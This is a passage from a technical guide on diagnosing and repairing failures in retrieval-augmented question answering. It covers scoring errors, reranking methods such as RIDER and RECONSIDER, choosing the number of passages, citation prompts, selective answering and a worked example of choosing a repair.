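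In a study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people accepted 24% to 43% of the answers that exact match rejected from four trained readers, and 63% of those from InstructGPT after it had seen examples of short answers. At those rates, roughly 360 to 950 of the 1,510 would be acceptable. About two thirds of the acceptable answers in that study differed from the reference only in wording or precision, so roughly 240 to 630 of the 1,510 would differ only in those ways. The study used single-fact questions, so the rates may not apply here. Reading 100 of the 1,510 would estimate the real share to within about 10 points.

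The 1,248 failures with a missing paragraph are not all retrieval errors either. When Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 335 answers became exact matches. Repeating the call with unchanged text, as a control, produced 17. Missing paragraphs alone therefore explain about 320 of the 2,758 failures, or 12%. Feng and colleagues' successive oracles had no such control. About 900 of the 1,248 still failed exact match with all the evidence, though wording probably accounts for some of these too.

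Errors made during the search can also lead to a wrong answer. In a version of the test where the agents searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, Diehl and Lim compared the agents' submitted answers with those from the fresh call. With GPT-4.1 mini, the fresh call corrected 254 answers out of 909 and made 33 correct ones wrong. With Haiku 4.5, it corrected 55 out of 409 and made 20 wrong. Part of the gain may come from better wording, since the two prompts ask for answers differently. Even so, a system that fails with its own notes in the input may succeed without them.

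Asking for only an answer can also prevent a model from connecting facts. Banerjee and colleagues changed the prompt to let models write up to three sentences of reasoning before answering, and dropped a requirement to cite lines, which had hurt some models. Accuracy rose by an average of 27.2 points on questions like the one about brandade, where the text supplies one fact and general knowledge the other, and by 8.5 points on questions that needed no such link. When the citation requirement stayed, the gains were 12.3 and 2.2 points. GPT-5 gained only 5.9 points from the first prompt, which suggests that this weakness is smaller in stronger models.

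Questions that ask for a list require a different kind of combination, because the reader has to find every item. A question about everything a person has painted may depend on remarks from many conversations. Of Singh's 282 multi-hop questions, the model answered 89 correctly and 92 incorrectly even though it had relevant context. Singh attributes much of this failure to incomplete lists.

### Errors in the last step

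A reader can find the right passage, understand the question and still return the wrong item. Longpre and colleagues describe a passage that mentions both where Abby graduated and where she earned her master's degree. Asked where she went to college, the model named the second university. In another example, the model was asked for the number of farmers in the United States and returned the number of agricultural workers, 757,900. The swap test had replaced the real figure with "1000 sq metres", so the model may have chosen a plausible value nearby over an absurd one. Readers also make this mistake with unedited documents. In the Gemini errors on PDF pages, the model usually cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

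Arithmetic errors occur when the answer isn't in the text and the reader has to calculate it. For example, a reader that calculates Marie Curie's age at death by subtracting her birth year from her death year gets 67 instead of 66. Both dates are in the passage, so neither a retrieval test nor a citation check would reveal the mistake. Joren and colleagues found failures of this kind but did not count them.

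An answer can also be correct but at the wrong level of detail. If the question asks when the 50th star was added to the US flag and the reference is "July 4, 1960", most people would accept "1960" but not "the 1960s". Exact match rejects both, while a lenient judge might accept both. The evaluator has to decide how precise an answer the question requires, ideally before reading any answers, and apply that standard to every system.

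The table lists a test for each symptom, to be used after a person or a reliable judge has confirmed that the passages are sufficient.

| Symptom | Test that confirms the cause |
|---|---|
| The answer contradicts the passage and matches the model's closed-book answer | Swap the answer in the passage for a plausible alternative. If the model's answer stays the same, it is not using the passage |
| The answer matches the passage but is false | Check the passage against an independent source |
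| The model declines to answer | Remove the option to decline, and run the original prompt on unanswerable questions as well |
| The model has read all the passages but connects them wrongly | Start a new call with only the question and the passages, then one that states the separate facts |
| The model takes the wrong name or number from the right passage | Supply only the sentence with the answer |
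| The model has the right figures but the wrong result | Have a program do the calculation with the figures the model extracted |
| The answer is too broad or too narrow | Repeat the question and specify the precision it requires |
| The answer is right but fails exact match | Have a person compare it with the reference |

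## Choosing a repair

Most repairs address only one cause of failure, so which ones are worth trying depends on the diagnosis. Many also cause a different kind of failure later, so an evaluator should know a repair's side effects before applying it.

### Reranking the passages

Sometimes the retriever finds the evidence but ranks it too low to reach the reader. A reranker can move it up. It is usually a separate neural model that does the same job as DPR's passage selection and is practical to run on the top 100 results.

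Reranking can help a lot when the first ranking is poor. For questions like the one about brandade, Banerjee and colleagues added an open reranking model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, to their embedding search of a million-character text. To be sure of including the evidence, they then had to keep about 21,000 characters instead of 217,000.

A reranker has less to correct when the first ranking is good. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) replaced BM25 with a stronger retriever and found that the same rerankers then helped much less. A reranker can also make the ranking worse on text unlike its training data. *SciRet* (2026) applied a reranker trained on MS MARCO, a set of general web search questions, to scientific text. The share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in a small collection and to 0.368 in a larger one.

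A reranker that reads only the beginning of a long document can miss the answer. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested 31 systems on long German documents. When they read only the first 1,024 tokens, every system ranked documents less accurately than a good first search, and even less accurately than BM25 alone. With 8,192 tokens, 22 or 23 of the 31 significantly improved the ranking, depending on the first search.

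### RIDER

*RIDER* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2021) reranks passages without training a new model. The reader first answers from the original passages. *RIDER* then moves every passage that contains one of the reader's top guesses to the front, keeps the rest in their original order, and runs the reader again. The final reader was a generative model that could take in only 1,024 tokens, or about 8 passages, so the order determined which passages it received. The table gives results on Natural Questions, in percent.

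| Reranking | Answer recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 70.7 | 77.0 | 45.3 |
| By the same reader's single guess | 58.6 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 46.4 |
| By ten guesses sampled from the same reader | 56.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 47.4 |
| By an extractive reader's top five guesses | 53.5 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 48.3 |

When RIDER used a single guess from the reader, recall at 1 rose by 12 points but exact match rose by only 1. Much of the recall gain came from questions the reader had already answered correctly, because RIDER moves passages containing the guess to the front. Only questions with a wrong first guess can improve. A wrong guess helps if it occurs in the same passage as the right answer, and hurts if it brings forward passages that support the mistake.

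Using more guesses covers more right answers but adds noise. When Mao and colleagues used ten of the extractive reader's guesses instead of one, recall at 1 fell from 60.4% to 50.3%, while recall at 10 rose from 77.3% to 80.0%.

RIDER also did better than two trained rerankers, the better of which gave an exact match of 46.3%. One of them, based on BERT, lowered recall at 5 from 70.7% to 67.6%. RIDER's string matching takes seconds, so most of the added computation is a second run of the reader. The 48.3% result took more computation because it also used an extractive reader with access to all the retrieved passages. Combining two readers probably explains part of its lead.

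### RECONSIDER

A reader may also have the right answer among its candidates but rank a wrong one higher. On the Natural Questions development set, DPR's reader ranked an accepted answer first for 40.3% of questions, but had one in its top five for 49.5% and in its top 25 for 62.4%.

Iyer, Min and colleagues (2021), in *RECONSIDER*, score these candidates again. They mark a candidate answer s inside its passage p with special symbols, and a second BERT model reads the question q with the marked passage. The model then only has to judge one given answer, where the original reader had to compare every possible span. If r is its score, the probability of candidate j is

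P(j) = exp(r(q, pⱼ, sⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(r(q, pₖ, sₖ))

Each step of RECONSIDER's training uses one correct candidate and 29 wrong ones from the original reader's 100 highest-scoring answers, so the model learns from mistakes that the reader scored highly. For "Who was the head of the Soviet Union when it collapsed?", DPR's reader ranked another Soviet leader first, and RECONSIDER moved Mikhail Gorbachev to the top.

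With RECONSIDER, exact match rose from 41.5% to 43.1% on Natural Questions and from 56.8% to 59.3% on TriviaQA, but barely changed on CuratedTREC (49.4% and 49.3%). Five candidates worked best, and adding more made little difference. A repair with a small average gain can change many individual answers. On the Natural Questions validation set, RECONSIDER corrected the answer to 6.1% of the questions but moved an accepted answer out of first place on 4.3%. If both are shares of all the questions, the net gain is 1.8 points, close to the 1.6-point gain on the test set.

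RECONSIDER needs a reader that outputs scored spans. With a generative reader, the closest equivalent is to sample several answers and have a model compare each with its passage.

### Choosing k

Retrieving more passages is the simplest way to raise answer recall, but it gives the reader more distractors. Suppose a larger k raises recall from r to r′ and lowers conditional reader accuracy from a₁ to a₁′, while accuracy without the answer stays at a₀. By the accuracy identity, the system improves only if

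(r′ − r)(a₁′ − a₀) > r(a₁ − a₁′)

For example, if recall rises from 0.80 to 0.88, a₁ falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and a₀ is 0.25, then the left side is 0.033 and the right side is 0.032. The 8-point gain in recall barely makes up for the 4-point loss in reading accuracy.

The best k therefore depends on the retriever. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that a reader did best with one or two documents from the paper's own strong retriever and about three from ColBERT, which was somewhat weaker. With BM25, the weakest, accuracy was still rising at five. Adding passages can still help after distractors start to accumulate. In *AuthTrace* (2026), going from 5 to 15 chunks lowered the share of supporting text, yet accuracy kept rising.

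Banerjee and colleagues varied k on their 50 questions about news articles and asked the models to cite the supporting lines. The figures are percentages.

| Chunks | Questions with every fact in the input | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 correct and fully cited | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct and fully cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 34 | 42 | 26 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 26 | 48 | 22 |
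| 50 | 58 | 72 | 20 | 70 | 16 |
| 200 | 90 | 76 | 22 | 74 | 12 |

As the number of retrieved chunks (k) increased, accuracy rose but the share of answers that were both correct and fully cited fell. The fall is partly an artefact of the scoring, which requires citations only for facts that the retriever found and so is easier to satisfy when the retriever misses some. With 4 chunks, only 14% of questions had every fact in the input, yet GPT-5 got full credit on 34%.

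The best number of passages to retrieve, k, also varies by question. *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) sets k separately for each question from the distribution of its similarity scores, without training or extra model calls. The method matched or beat a fixed k and used as little as a tenth of the tokens in the full text. But it retrieved only about 70% of the relevant passages, a serious loss when a question needs all of them.

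### Training the reader on realistic contexts

If a reader fails on sufficient contexts but does much better without the distractors, training may help. The training contexts should resemble what the retriever will supply. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained copies of Fusion-in-Decoder on Natural Questions with 10 passages per question, of which one, two or three were supporting, depending on the copy. A passage counted as supporting if it contained an accepted answer and another reader could extract that answer from it. The table gives exact match in percent.

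| Supporting passages in training | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 76.8 |
| Equal mixture | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 81.2 |

Each reader did best on the kind of context it had trained on. When only one supporting passage was present, the reader trained with three scored 16 points lower than the reader trained with one. The reader trained on a mixture of contexts had the best average, but in each test it scored 1 to 2 points lower than the reader trained on that kind of context. The number of passages in training mattered much less than the share that supported the answer.

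The readers differed in how strongly they focused on the evidence. In a test with three supporting passages out of ten, the reader trained with one supporting passage directed 56% of its attention to the supporting passages at the ninth of its 12 layers, compared with 47% for the reader trained with three. Akimoto and colleagues used this difference to correct a mismatch without retraining, by adjusting how selectively the reader distributes its attention.

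A deployed system that gets a better retriever may also need a retrained reader. When given three supporting passages, the reader trained with one scored 4.4 points below the reader trained with three. These experiments cover one architecture with a small language model, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for questions about a fixed collection. Most of its training examples combine a question with its gold document and four distractors, and the rest combine a question with distractors only. The target answer is a short chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4, that quotes the gold document before giving the result.

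After RAFT training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 35.3% on HotpotQA. When given retrieved documents, a copy trained only on questions and answers scored 4.4%, and the original model scored 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores mostly reflect answers in the wrong format, so the gain is little evidence of better reading. GPT-3.5 scored 41.5% with retrieved documents and no special training. On questions about two collections of programming documentation, RAFT beat the copy trained only on questions and answers by 0.3 points or less.

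Training the model on reasoning that quoted the documents raised its score by 10 points on HotpotQA but lowered it by 1.6 points on one of the programming sets. The best share of training examples that included the gold document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Leaving the gold document out makes the model memorise the answer, as Longpre and colleagues found with readers trained on poor retrieval results. Memorising may help when the test questions concern the same documents as the training questions, but it is a bad idea when the collection changes.

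### Requiring citations

When the evidence is in the input but the reader overlooks it, a simpler repair is to number the lines and ask for the supporting line numbers before the answer, so that the reader has to locate the evidence first. Banerjee and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asked only for the answer, using long inputs that contained every gold article. The first three models answered 50 questions and the others 200. The figures are percentages.

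| Model | Answer only | With line numbers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 86 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 82 | +14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 88.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75 | 54 | −21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 75.5 | 48.2 | −27 |

GPT-5's score changed by two questions and Gemini's by one, which could easily be chance. Claude's gain is probably real, since it also gained 12 points with 10 retrieved chunks. The prompt clearly hurt the two weakest readers, which had trouble producing the answer and the citations together. For those readers, asking for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer is a better first choice, because it raised accuracy more in the same group's tests with hidden sentences.

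Strict formats can also cause refusals. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested a system that checks the format of the citations, retries up to three times if the check fails, and then returns a fixed refusal. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, the retries failed about 40% of the time. Some of those refusals may be justified, since the documents may not contain text the model could quote.

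A correct citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model may answer from parametric knowledge and then look for a passage that fits. *VeriCite* (2025) adds a step that checks the cited evidence before the final answer, which improved the citations but only maintained answer accuracy. Better citations help users who need to check answers, but they don't repair a reader that answers incorrectly.

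### Finding more evidence

If the context is insufficient and the evidence is not in the top 100 either, reranking can't help, so the search itself has to change. Banerjee and colleagues improved retrieval for questions that identify a research paper by its author or a few words of its title. They put the paper's title in front of each paragraph before computing its embedding. The share of questions with all the evidence in the top 10 rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.473 to 0.607, and its refusals fell from 27% to 20%. The change only required rebuilding the index once, but it would help less with questions that don't refer to a document.

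A system can also search again with a new query, which suits multi-hop questions whose second passage shares no words with the question. The benefit tends to shrink with each round. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) scored the documents that rerankers selected during repeated searches. The scores fell from the first round to the last for almost every reranker, mainly because individual documents were less relevant. Each extra round therefore adds distractors along with any new evidence. A good reranker reduces the need for more rounds. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), an agent made fewer searches with the paper's reranker than with two others. The gains levelled off or reversed when the reranker ordered more than 30 or 40 documents at once.

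Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency rater to decide when to search again, but they did not test this.

### Selective answering

If a question still lacks evidence, the system has to decide whether to answer it. Declining whenever the rater labels a context insufficient is simple but discards many right answers, because the models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, this policy would lose 33 right answers per 100 questions to avoid at most 23 wrong ones.

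Joren and colleagues instead combine the label with the model's own confidence. For models that they could query cheaply, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model several times whether its answers were correct. For commercial models, they asked once for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, which is smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A logistic regression then combines the two signals to predict wrong answers. Written as the probability of a right answer, it is

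P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s)))

where c is the confidence, s is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from questions with known answers. The system answers only when this probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1, and the threshold is 0.6. At a confidence of 0.6, the probability is 0.69 if the context is sufficient and 0.45 if it is not, so the system answers only in the first case. At a confidence of 0.9, the probability is 0.67 even if the context is insufficient, so the system answers in both cases.

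Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises accuracy on those questions. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the label raised that accuracy by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so low confidence already identified most errors.

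Selective answering leaves the reader unchanged, so it can't introduce new reading errors, and the operator can move the threshold at any time. However, it doesn't produce more right answers, and it requires a second model and labelled questions to fit the weights.

### Training a reader to decline

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach a model when to decline. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three versions of 2,000 examples. The first kept all the correct answers, the second replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know", and the third replaced the same number but only where the context was insufficient. The table gives the percentages of right answers, refusals and wrong answers.

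| Version | MuSiQue: right | Declined | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| All answers kept | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| "I don't know" if insufficient | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

Every fine-tuned version refused to answer less often than the original model and gave more wrong answers. Adding "I don't know" to the training data produced a few more refusals than keeping all the answers, but also fewer right answers.

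The experiment by Joren and colleagues is weak evidence against adding refusals to training data in general, because they tested one small model and report that training was unstable. They also kept the saved version with the most right answers, which favours versions that rarely decline. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that adding refusals will reliably prevent wrong answers.

### A worked decision

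A hypothetical system passes 10 passages to its reader. The evaluator has corrected the scores of 1,000 development questions by checking samples by hand, and uses a model to rate whether each context is sufficient to answer the question.

The context is sufficient for 62% of the questions. The reader gets 84% of these right and 30% of the others, so overall accuracy is 0.62 × 0.84 + 0.38 × 0.30, or 63.5%. On the questions with sufficient context, giving the reader only the gold passages raises its accuracy from 84% to 88%. For another 24% of the questions, the evidence is in the top 100 passages but not the top 10. When the evaluator supplies that evidence directly, the reader gets 75% of these questions right.

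The next table assumes that the reader's accuracy without sufficient evidence stays at 30%.

| Repair | Contexts with sufficient evidence (%) | Expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 63.5 |
| Remove every distractor from the sufficient contexts | 62 | 66.0 |
| Pass on all 100 passages; the reader's accuracy on sufficient contexts falls to 70% | 86 | 64.4 |
| Perfect reranking of the top 100 into 10 | 86 | 74.3 |
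| An actual reranker, tried on 200 of the questions | 78 | 70.7 |

Reranking is the clear choice. Reading the current contexts better could add at most 2.5 points, so training the reader or asking for citations is not worth the effort yet. Searching again could help only the 14% of questions whose evidence is missing from the top 100. Selective answering might make the system safer, but it would not raise the number of correct answers. The trial covered only 200 questions, so its 78% could be off by about 6 points, and the real gain is probably between 5 and 10 points.

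After installing the reranker, the evaluator should run the old and new systems on 1,000 fresh questions, with the same reader, prompt, judge and scoring rules. If the new system fixes 105 answers and breaks 38, the net gain is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points. Both counts matter because a modest net gain can include many new errors, as it did with RECONSIDER.

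The evaluator should then measure sufficiency again on the text that reaches the reader, to check that accuracy rose for the expected reason. Shortening the input can remove the answer, as it did in *Recall Is Not Enough*. If accuracy rises but the share of sufficient contexts does not, the gain came from something else, such as the order of the passages or the length of the input.

The contexts for the 38 broken answers show what to adjust next. If the old contexts were sufficient and the new ones are not, the reranker is discarding evidence, and passing on 15 passages instead of 10 may recover it. If the new contexts are still sufficient, the reranker is probably bringing in more convincing distractors, and training the reader is worth considering.
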